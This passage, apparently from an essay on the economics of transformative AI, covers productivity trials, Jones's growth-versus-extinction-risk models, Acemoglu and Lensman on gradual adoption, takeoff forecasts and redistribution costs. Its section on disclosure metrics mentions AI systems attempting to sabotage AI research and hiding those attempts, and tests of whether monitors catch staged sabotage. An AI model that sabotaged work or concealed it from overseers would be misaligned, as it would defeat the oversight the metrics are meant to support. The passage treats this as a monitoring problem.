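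The ChatGPT study, the payroll data and the Federal Reserve's assessment mostly concern ordinary adoption of AI. They can show who benefits and who loses work, but they might not show whether an AI company has automated its research, because that could happen while the rest of the economy barely changed.

That is partly why Becker, who led METR's first trial, gives studies of "yesterday's AI" a low priority. The trial's headline result was out of date within a year, which supports his view. He still wants more trials on real technical work and surveys that follow the same workers over time.

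Old results can be useful even after the models have changed. The acceleration estimate depends on how much the benefit of AI grows from one model to the next, which nobody can calculate without figures for earlier models. Programmers misjudged their own speed, and that finding is about people as much as software, so it remains a reason to distrust today's surveys. Economists will also need payroll data from before any large disruption to recognise one, particularly if the effects on jobs arrive after 2027.

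In early 2026, the median respondent to METR's survey said that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 2, up from 1.3 a year earlier, and expected that figure to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would show whether their reported gains had grown as fast as they predicted. Only another trial could show whether the gains were real.

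## What have economists proposed for governing AI?

One of the most important decisions governments have to make about AI before better data arrive is how much danger to accept in return for faster growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner studied this for all technologies advancing together. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considered AI alone and asked how much risk of human extinction a society should accept for the growth AI offers.

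### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In Jones's first model, a society chooses how long to use a powerful AI. While it does, consumption grows by 10 percent a year, and the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent. The society should stop when

v = g/δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6 today. The right-hand side is 10. The society should therefore keep using the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10.

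How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which γ again measures:

- **γ = 1.** Each doubling of consumption halves the value of one more unit. v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so it reaches 10 only when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. This takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 33 percent.
- **γ = 2.** Each doubling cuts the value of one more unit by three-quarters. If c is consumption relative to today, then v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 1.57. This takes 4.5 years, and the total risk is 4 percent.

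If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the right-hand side would be 5. Since v is already 6, the society shouldn't use the AI at all, whichever value of γ is right. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the model is more useful for finding which disagreements matter than for choosing a policy.

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the moment society adopts AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting:

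| What AI provides if people survive | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk. If death counts as 0 and a year of life at today's living standards as 6, a year with unlimited consumption counts as only 7. A society would therefore accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get unlimited consumption. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would provide half the gain anyway, so the limit falls to about 7 percent.

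Longer lives change the answer because extra years of life don't lose value as they add up, the way extra consumption does. When Jones also gives the future more weight, a society offered unlimited consumption and half the death rate would accept a 91 percent chance of extinction. In the model, longer lives mean a larger population in every future generation, and with little discounting the benefits add up to an enormous total. Few people would take that gamble, which is a good reason to distrust the method when it gives the far future nearly full weight.

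Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. His models also leave out safety research and the option of waiting for it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds a pause before society adopts AI. After a 2025 correction, its calculations favoured pausing in some cases.

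Like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Jones assumes that a single planner decides for everyone. By his reasoning, poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people because they gain more from extra consumption. But the companies that make the decision are in rich countries, and nothing in the model ensures that poor people would receive the gains.

### How much should society spend on safety?

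Society could pay to reduce AI's existential risk instead of giving up the growth AI might bring. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, started from the $10 million value that US policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger lies within the next 20 years, this could justify spending 5 percent of GDP every year.

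That figure applies to spending that removes the whole risk. If the money removed only a tenth of it, the same reasoning would justify about 0.5 percent. Jones varied assumptions like this one in a fuller model and found that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was worthwhile in most cases, even when the model gave no weight to future generations. For the United States, 1 percent is about $300 billion, less than half of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026.

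In his March 2025 draft, Jones compares this with covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Doctors could count covid deaths, but the probability of an AI catastrophe and the effect of spending to reduce it are both judgments. According to DT Next, Jones wrote that the question at first seemed to him "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics".

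Jones's estimate is still useful because it doesn't require concern for the far future. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that a democratic government can't base its policy on the longtermist case, because the same reasoning would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. People who reject Jones's estimate therefore need to dispute the size of the risk or the effectiveness of the spending, and there are serious grounds for disputing either.

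### The case for adopting AI gradually

Jones treats the risk as known in his models. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) studied what society should do when it doesn't yet know whether a technology is harmful but can learn over time. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. If the new one turns out to be harmful, some sectors can't switch back. They give the example of schools, which might be unable to remove chatbots even after finding that chatbots harm learning.

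In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful, and the harm would take 20 years to appear on average. It would cost between one and five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it. Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. If it improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, their formulas give these results:

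| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance that the technology is harmful | Share of sectors that should use it | Share that would use it without regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 7% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 92% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 100% |

Firms move too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. In the last column, a firm whose technology would do damage worth four times its output counts only half of it. Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, which would then have little reason to wait.

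Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing use of the technology at a rate equal to the expected harm a firm imposes on others. The ideal tax would differ by sector, but governments may not know enough to set it. A single tax rate can slow adoption in every sector without correcting the order in which sectors adopt. As an alternative, governments could let low-risk sectors decide whether to use the technology and ban it in high-risk sectors until a later date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, though the term more often means a supervised trial.

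Their most surprising result is that faster improvement can justify slower adoption, because more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years, compared with about 40 at 2.6 percent. But the 60-year figure also depends heavily on the 4 percent discount rate. At that rate, permanent damage that grows by 2.6 percent a year adds up to about 71 times the first year's damage, while damage that grows by 3.8 percent adds up to 500 times. The model stops working if growth reaches the discount rate, so it can't represent explosive growth.

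Several other changes to Acemoglu and Lensman's model would weaken the case for delay. The model assumes that society learns equally fast however few sectors use the technology, but if harms appear only in use, some early adoption is necessary to find them. If the harm is smaller than the benefit, faster improvement becomes a reason to adopt sooner. If regulation can prevent misuse directly, quick adoption may be best. The model also covers only the use of AI, not its development, and a company could build a dangerous system while most businesses were still using older ones.

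### What should AI companies disclose?

Society can learn about the dangers of automated AI research only if the companies doing it release information. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics for this purpose. The metrics are meant to track the extent of automation, its effect on AI progress, and what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap by producing more work than people can review, or narrow it, because AI systems leave detailed records and can help with the checking.

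Six of the metrics show how the approach works:

| Metric | What an increase could mean | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing's share of research spending | AI is replacing researchers | Larger training runs also raise it |
| Researchers' time spent reviewing AI work | People are doing more oversight | Time doesn't show how careful the review is |
| Use of AI in major decisions | Mistakes by AI would matter more | Staff may understate it |
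| Defects in AI-generated work | Oversight is falling behind | Companies may define defects differently |
| Attempts by AI to sabotage research | The research needs more oversight | AI systems may hide them |
| Share of staged sabotage that staff and monitoring tools catch | Oversight is improving | Tests may be unrealistic |

No metric is reliable alone. The number of researchers, for example, could rise until shortly before full automation, because AI makes each researcher more valuable. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. They would be especially worried if AI took part in more major decisions while defects in its work increased. They also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up their other research.

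Some of this information is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect it confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals, starting with computing use, spending, major decisions and sabotage attempts. Outside researchers could estimate headcounts and computing use from public sources. Cunningham and colleagues have also asked for some of these data.

Companies have since released part of what Chan and colleagues wanted. Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic's later figures cover staff productivity, Claude's role in research, and the company's ability to oversee AI agents and intervene in their work. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* in September 2026 and said the public needs such information to have a meaningful voice in AI's future.

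These disclosures can be hard to interpret. For example, The Rundown AI reported that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI services a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. But OpenAI didn't disclose what it pays to provide those services, so outsiders can't use the figure to calculate computing's share of research spending. OpenAI also reported 3.1 "agent-workdays", which are the time agents spend running, converted into eight-hour days. As eWeek pointed out, this doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace.

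A more serious gap is that nobody has agreed what to do when a metric gets worse. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Chan and colleagues didn't define when automation becomes excessive, and that the companies it discusses haven't proposed thresholds that would trigger limits either. Without a threshold, a company could report every month that oversight was falling behind and change nothing.

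### Who would pay for sharing the gains?

If labour's share of income falls, people who live on wages could become worse off in a richer economy. An NBER research agenda by Erik Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Ajay Agrawal treats the effects on inequality and social safety nets as open questions. Possible responses include income support, guaranteed jobs, public ownership of shares, and higher taxes on capital. Rough arithmetic for today's US economy, with output of $30 trillion and about 270 million adults, gives a sense of the costs:

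| Policy | Cost |
|---|---|
| $12,000 a year for every adult | $3.2 trillion a year, or 11% of GDP |
| Jobs at $40,000 a year for 10 million people | $400 billion a year, or 1.3% of GDP |
| A public fund large enough to pay every adult $12,000 from a 4% return | $81 trillion once, or 2.7 times GDP |

Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected AI to eliminate roughly ten million jobs by 2050 if it advanced rapidly. Helping only those workers would cost much less than paying everyone, but officials would have to decide who had lost a job because of AI. If output tripled, the universal payment would cost less than 4 percent of GDP. It would be hardest to afford if AI cut wages without making the economy much larger.

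A public fund has the advantage that its payments rise with company profits, but small holdings would make little difference. A tenth of a company worth $1 trillion would pay about $15 per adult each year at a 4 percent return. A government that owned part of an AI company could also be less willing to regulate it strictly, because the government would share in the company's profits.

Taxes become harder to raise as wages become a smaller share of output. Suppose a government takes 25 percent of wages and 15 percent of income from capital. If wages fall from 55 to 45 percent of output, revenue drops from 20.5 to 19.5 percent of output. If wages fall to 5 percent, revenue drops to 15.5 percent. Taxing capital more could replace the lost revenue, but in an economy where machines build machines, growth depends on investment. In Trammell and Korinek's example, a tax that reduced investment from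 30 to 25 percent of output would cut growth from 10 to 7.5 percent a year. A tax on consumption would avoid much of this slowdown, but poor people spend a larger share of their income, so it would burden them most unless the government returned some of the money.

### Could a company steer AI towards helping workers?

Economists who study directed technical change want to influence which machines companies build, whereas redistribution helps people after machines have replaced them. In their theory, inventors work on whatever pays best, so changing the incentives would change the technology they develop. Peter McCrory's team hopes to test this at Anthropic.

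At the Harvard event where McCrory described the project, the economist Jason Furman asked whether an AI that replaced his research assistant would be helping a worker or displacing one. McCrory answered that it would do both, according to The Harvard Crimson. Anthropic's labels for how people use Claude wouldn't capture the displacement, because the research assistant takes no part in the conversation. To find out whether steering had worked, Anthropic would need to know how employment and pay changed across the whole workplace.

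Competition is another obstacle. If Anthropic made Claude less useful for replacing staff, employers could buy a rival's model instead. A tax or subsidy that covered every developer would avoid this problem, but governments would have to distinguish the two kinds of AI. McCrory also said that his research should help society make choices that Anthropic shouldn't make alone. He expects AI to widen inequality between workers, since the people adopting it tend to be better paid already.

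### "We Must Act Now"

Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham organised a public statement, released on 13 July 2026, whose main demand was also to steer AI towards helping people. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it by the first day, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced in *We Must Act Now* (2026). Within days, close to 2,000 people had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*.

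The signatories wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". They said this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster, and could bring large job losses and major gains in living standards. They called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it.

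The statement's signatories included people who rarely agree, such as Paul Krugman, Tyler Cowen and the historian Niall Ferguson. The Next Web also listed the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun as signatories. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and Korinek was working at Anthropic when he helped organise the statement. Acemoglu signed too, despite his low forecast of AI's effect on productivity. He argued that the industry's pursuit of AGI amounts to a plan to push people out of meaningful work.

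Axios attributed the statement's broad support to its short, vague wording. The 88-word statement doesn't endorse any particular tax, law or limit on AI. It is good evidence that many leading economists take transformative AI seriously, but weak evidence that they agree on a policy.

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing. He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and thought the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. His objection is stronger against permanent rules based on guesses than against collecting data or temporarily limiting uses that would be hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman's model offers a reason to impose such limits before the evidence is complete.

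### What have governments adopted?

Governments have gone furthest in collecting evidence. Britain established the AI Economics Institute in June 2026, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) calls it the first government-backed body of its kind. The Treasury and the technology department run it jointly. They modelled it on the AI Security Institute, which also combines civil servants with outside specialists and has some independence within government. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT who signed "We Must Act Now" along with his fellow directors at the MIT Stone Center.

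The institute will study productivity, jobs and growth, and model how different paths of AI development could affect the economy. It doesn't set policy. More than 20 large companies have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to share "insights" about AI use, a looser commitment than sharing specified data. The institute's stated remit doesn't include the automation of AI research, so it may never collect the metrics that matter most for takeoff.

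The European Union's AI Act, like part of Acemoglu and Lensman's proposal, regulates AI more strictly in high-risk uses. But the European Commission drafted the Act before the two economists wrote their paper, and the Act mostly sets conditions for those uses instead of delaying them until the technology has proved safe.

The more expensive proposals have made less progress. No government spends close to 1 percent of GDP (about £30 billion a year in Britain) on reducing existential risk from AI, and no country has introduced a permanent universal income to replace wages lost to AI.

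## Has economic training improved the debate?

Economists can improve the debate about takeoff only if other people use their work. Several groups outside economics now discuss AI in economic terms. Some have adopted an equation or estimate from economists, while others share only words such as "productivity" and "bottleneck". Shared words alone may not show that economists influenced these groups, because computer scientists already had their own versions of some of these ideas.

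### An equation borrowed from growth theory

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest case of direct use. Most of its 22 authors are computer scientists. They include three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. Korinek is also an author.

They use Jones's equation to estimate how fast AI could accelerate. They assume AI does all the research, so that research effort rises in proportion to software quality, A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research. Each doubling of A then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months.

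The λ estimate of 1.40 deserved questioning, because in Jones's theory duplicated effort keeps λ at or below one. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. The high value may reflect poor data, since Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published authors. With the same return to research, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17 if λ is 1, and nearly four years if λ is 0.5.

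This went uncaught even though Whitfill is an economist, Korinek is an author, and Cunningham and Cheryl Wu, one of Cunningham's co-authors, are thanked for comments. The equation is still useful because it shows exactly which number a critic should dispute.

The equation also fits AI less well than it fits a national economy. Chan and colleagues point out that A should cover both cheaper AI and more capable AI, and that nobody knows how to weigh the two. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how cheaply it can run a trained model. Existing estimates of the return to research instead use the cost of training a model, and the return could differ between the two costs.

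Economists' work also affected the policy proposals. Cunningham and colleagues asked companies how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Within about two months, Chan and colleagues cited them and suggested that governments consider requiring companies to report this.

This is strong evidence that people in the debate use economic models, but weak evidence that independent researchers find them persuasive. Korinek and Davidson are authors on both the paper and one of the economic models it cites, and two of the economists whose work it relies on commented on a draft. Better evidence would be a group with no such ties changing its forecast after adopting an economic model.

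### A forecast that moved by five years

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, comes closer to that. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, studied philosophy and then worked at OpenAI. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

The model behind the scenario contained an economic mistake. It implied that if AI permanently doubled the productivity of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In Jones's equation, the extra speed fades as ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project said it had made the mistake without noticing, and corrected it in its *AI Futures Model* (2025).

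Using one forecaster's median settings, the new model moved the arrival of a superhuman AI programmer from January 2027 to December 2031. The group divided the delay among four changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns, and less help from AI before it automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experimental compute added as an input to research | 1 year |
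| Updated estimates of other quantities | 1 year |

Of the changes, only diminishing returns and experimental compute come from economic models of research. Together they account for between one and three years. This is a range because the first row also includes a correction to how much AI helps along the way. The effect on a well-known forecast is large, and it made the forecast less dramatic.

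It still doesn't show that economists were needed. Davidson, who isn't an economist, included diminishing returns in his 2023 model, two years before *AI 2027* left them out. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical guide to his model, shows that it was built around three production functions, one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research.

### Uplift and revenue as forecasting tools

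In 2026 the AI Futures Project, which had relied only on METR's time horizon to forecast the automation of coding, added two economic measures, uplift in coding and the revenue of the leading AI company. Automation of coding is also defined by an economic choice, as the point when the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

The simplest version of the uplift method takes the speed-up from AI, subtracts one, and assumes the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The remainder must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from mid-2026, the milestone would arrive in the first half of 2028.

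The date depends heavily on the first number. If uplift was 1.2, the wait would be about 33 months, and if it was 4, about 13. Kokotajlo used METR's second trial of programmers as a rough lower bound and Anthropic's staff survey as evidence for a higher figure. Measurements by economists and their colleagues therefore affect the forecast directly. But the method extends a trend. It has no production function and doesn't explain why uplift should keep growing, although the group's full model includes both.

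The revenue method is even less of an economic model. According to the AI Futures Project, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group extends this trend until revenue reaches the level it would expect from a company that had just automated coding. It acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. A rise in prices could therefore look like progress in AI.

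All the methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. However, the same forecasters chose the inputs for each method, and the group concedes that they may have unknowingly leaned towards their existing views. The agreement would be more convincing if separate teams had chosen the inputs.

### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic's threshold for the danger from automated research is a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, caused by AI itself. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to the index and to Anthropic's internal version of it, the company looks for an acceleration by fitting two straight lines to its models' scores over time. If scores rose by 15 points a year along the first line and 30 along the second, the pace of progress would have doubled.

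The index uses a method from educational testing, and fitting lines to a trend is common in every science, so neither comes from economists. Economics becomes useful for explaining why scores rise faster, because one possible cause is that Anthropic bought more chips. Economists designed growth accounting to separate such causes, but it would need spending data that Anthropic hasn't published.

A production function also helps explain a puzzle in Anthropic's figures. By the second quarter of 2026, its engineers were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, yet the company said that AI's overall effect on its research was "well short of" a doubling. METR (2026) used a production function to estimate how much the extra code would raise each researcher's output. Allowing for AI's greater help with unimportant code, it estimated a 2.3- to 2.7-fold gain. The true gain could be lower if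 the new code is padded, hardly useful, or written partly because directing an AI is fun.

Individual researchers can become more than twice as productive without doubling the pace of progress, since research also needs computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making labour four times as fast would make progress 1.75 times as fast. If the elasticity is constant, each 1 percent gain in labour adds about 0.4 percent to progress. METR's range would then make progress 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast, and Anthropic's threshold would require a gain in labour of about 5.6-fold. Redwood Research estimated that the gain was only 1.55-fold, which implies that progress was about 20 percent faster.

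Sometimes the shared ideas don't come from economics. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic explains its bottlenecks with Amdahl's law, a computing rule from 1967. If a computer can speed up only part of a program, the rest limits the total gain, much as weak links limit economic growth. Korinek commented on a draft, but engineers at Anthropic would have known the rule without him.

### The case against economists

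Chris Leong opposes building the economics of transformative AI as a separate field. He grants that economics has some useful ways of framing questions, but he thinks that it inclines people to expect ordinary effects, that its record on advanced AI is poor, and that the effort to build the field has started too late. He would have been keener five years earlier. He now prefers projects in which economics is one discipline among several.

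The surveys partly support his point about ordinary effects. Economists thought rapid AI progress was about as likely as other specialists did but expected it to change the economy less, which is a bias only if their forecasts turn out wrong.

The record is harder to judge because economists made so few forecasts of AI progress. Nordhaus's test failed to predict what followed, and Hanson expected brain emulation. Outside economics, the computer scientist Shane Legg has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028 since 2001, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that it will arrive in 2029. Both forecasts look much better today than they once did. The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario and found that events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted speed. No economist has published and scored a comparably detailed scenario.

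Basing a forecast on an economic model doesn't guarantee an accurate date. For Davidson's takeoff model, better measurements mattered more than better theory. The model originally put human-level AI in 2040. The same equations give the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computing power and algorithms, both of which had improved faster than Davidson expected.

Leong's point about timing applies most strongly to academic publishing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner spent six years on one paper. But Chan and colleagues cited *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* about two months after it appeared, so economists can work quickly when they post papers online before peer review. Chan and colleagues' paper is also the kind Leong prefers, written by an economist together with computer scientists, a philosopher and legal scholars.

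### Checking a list of errors

A physicist who had spent several months corresponding with economists about AI published a more specific critique in April 2026. He thought that fewer than a dozen economists took transformative AI seriously, and that a single pessimistic paper by Acemoglu had done much to stifle the field. He complained that most models of the whole economy leave out unemployment and social disruption. He also argued that Restrepo hadn't worked out how low wages would fall as computing gets cheaper. He calculated that a day's pay could fall below the price of a day's rice by 2029.

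He wrote that only one paper, by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, had directly tackled recursive self-improvement and its links to the physical economy. But Aghion, Jones and Jones had derived conditions for runaway growth from automated research in 2017. Epoch AI's *GATE*, published in March 2025, also connects research on software and hardware to investment and output. GATE is an imperfect counterexample because, as the AI Futures Project notes, its authors don't claim it accurately describes progress after full automation, but it does model the links he was looking for.

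The physicist also reported Acemoglu's forecast as a gain of 0.5 percent of GDP over ten years. Epoch AI gives it as less than 2 percent, which is still modest. The physicist had probably confused productivity with output, since 0.5 percent is close to Acemoglu's estimate for productivity alone. Output would rise by more because firms would also invest more.

It is just as easy to confuse a level with a growth rate, two quantities that economists spend years learning to distinguish. Coey describes one of Jones and Tonetti's results as output 4 percent higher by 2040. The physicist cites their fastest scenario as growth of 4 percent a year by 2030. Raising output 4 percent by 2040 takes only about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, whereas an economy growing by 4 percent a year doubles in 18 years.

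The physicist also gave economists some credit. He agreed that physical work would delay the effects of an intelligence explosion, and he praised a model by Konrad Kording, a computer scientist, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist. By his account, wages in that model rise until AI has automated about 40 percent of purely intellectual tasks, and then fall.

One reader replied that economists weren't ignoring the subject, since the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas had published scenarios in June 2025 that included both human extinction and an economy transformed by AI. The reader thought economists publish little because they have little to say. Economics studies how people allocate scarce resources, but nothing is scarce if everyone is dead, and no data exist for a world in which AI has made intelligence abundant. Another reader blamed professional habit. Economists have spent 200 years correctly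 explaining that machines don't destroy work overall, and they find it hard to see when that argument might stop applying.

The second explanation is more persuasive. Economists can study how a transformed world might arrive without data from that world, because chips, researchers and time are scarce until then. Jones has also shown that economists can say something about extinction by asking how much people should pay to avoid it.

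### What economists say they can add

In *Economists, mobilize*, Becker acknowledges that many economists will say they have nothing to contribute, but he thinks they are wrong. He quotes his METR colleague Tom Cunningham, who thinks there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI will exceed people at nearly all non-physical tasks within ten years. Cunningham argues that this would be an unprecedented shock and that economists should treat it as urgently as they treated the Second World War or covid-19.

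The argument doesn't require short timelines. Someone who thinks the shock has a 15 percent chance of happening could still want far more than a few dozen economists to prepare for it. Whether economists would prepare better than other researchers is a separate question, and Becker answers it with a list of work they could do.

Besides trials and repeated surveys of technical workers, he wants people and AI systems to attempt very open-ended tasks with equal budgets, and experts to judge the results. He also wants theories that explain what a reported speed-up in research measures and why AI is so much better at some tasks than others. Another of his projects is to work out which company data would be most informative. Cunningham and colleagues have since done part of this, and Chan and colleagues used that work in their policy proposals.

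Becker says that much of METR's work, including his own, "falls embarrassingly short" of what the subject needs. He treats this as a reason to recruit better-trained economists, who could improve on it.

More fundamentally, economists have no standard model of AI progress to teach the people they recruit. Their papers differ on whether researchers can substitute for experiments, whether more AI workers can substitute for better ones, and how to measure software quality. A forecaster therefore has to choose among several models that can give opposite answers. Economists have been more successful at showing where forecasts differ than at producing one that others should adopt.

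### Training or selection?

Even if economists in AI safety reason well about takeoff, their training may not be the cause, because economists who join the field may differ from those who don't. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 economists expect transformative AI within 20 years. If 30 of those 100 and 10 of the other 900 start working on AI, three-quarters of the economists in the field will expect it, compared with a tenth of the profession, even though nobody has changed their mind.

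Becker's appeal suggests that this selection is strong. He urges economists to speak up even if colleagues think they are cranks, and says he knows tenured professors at leading departments who privately agree with Cunningham. Those who join the debate openly are therefore likely to hold stronger views, or have less to lose, than those who stay quiet.

People with different training have estimated the return to research, which allows a rough comparison. Eth and Davidson, who didn't train as economists, put it between 1 and 4. Cunningham and colleagues used 1, Tadepalli calculated 1.07, and Ho and Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The economists' figures all fall within Eth and Davidson's range, mostly near the bottom. Training could explain this, but the estimates also use different data, and the researchers read each other's work.

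Random selection would give better evidence. If a course on the economics of transformative AI had twice as many qualified applicants as places, its organisers could choose students by lottery and later compare them with the applicants who were not selected. This would measure the effect of a short course. To measure the effect of a whole economics degree, researchers would have to record students' views before graduate school and follow them alongside similar students in computer science.

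Views alone wouldn't show whether anyone reasoned better, so researchers could also pair economists with computer scientists who have similar timelines, give both groups the same flawed takeoff models, and count the mistakes each group finds. The original *AI 2027* model would suit this test because it left out diminishing returns. The test should also include mistakes that economists tend to make, such as ignoring the time it takes to train a new system, which Ord criticised. The AI Futures Project added that time to its own model in 2026 and found that very fast takeoffs became less likely.
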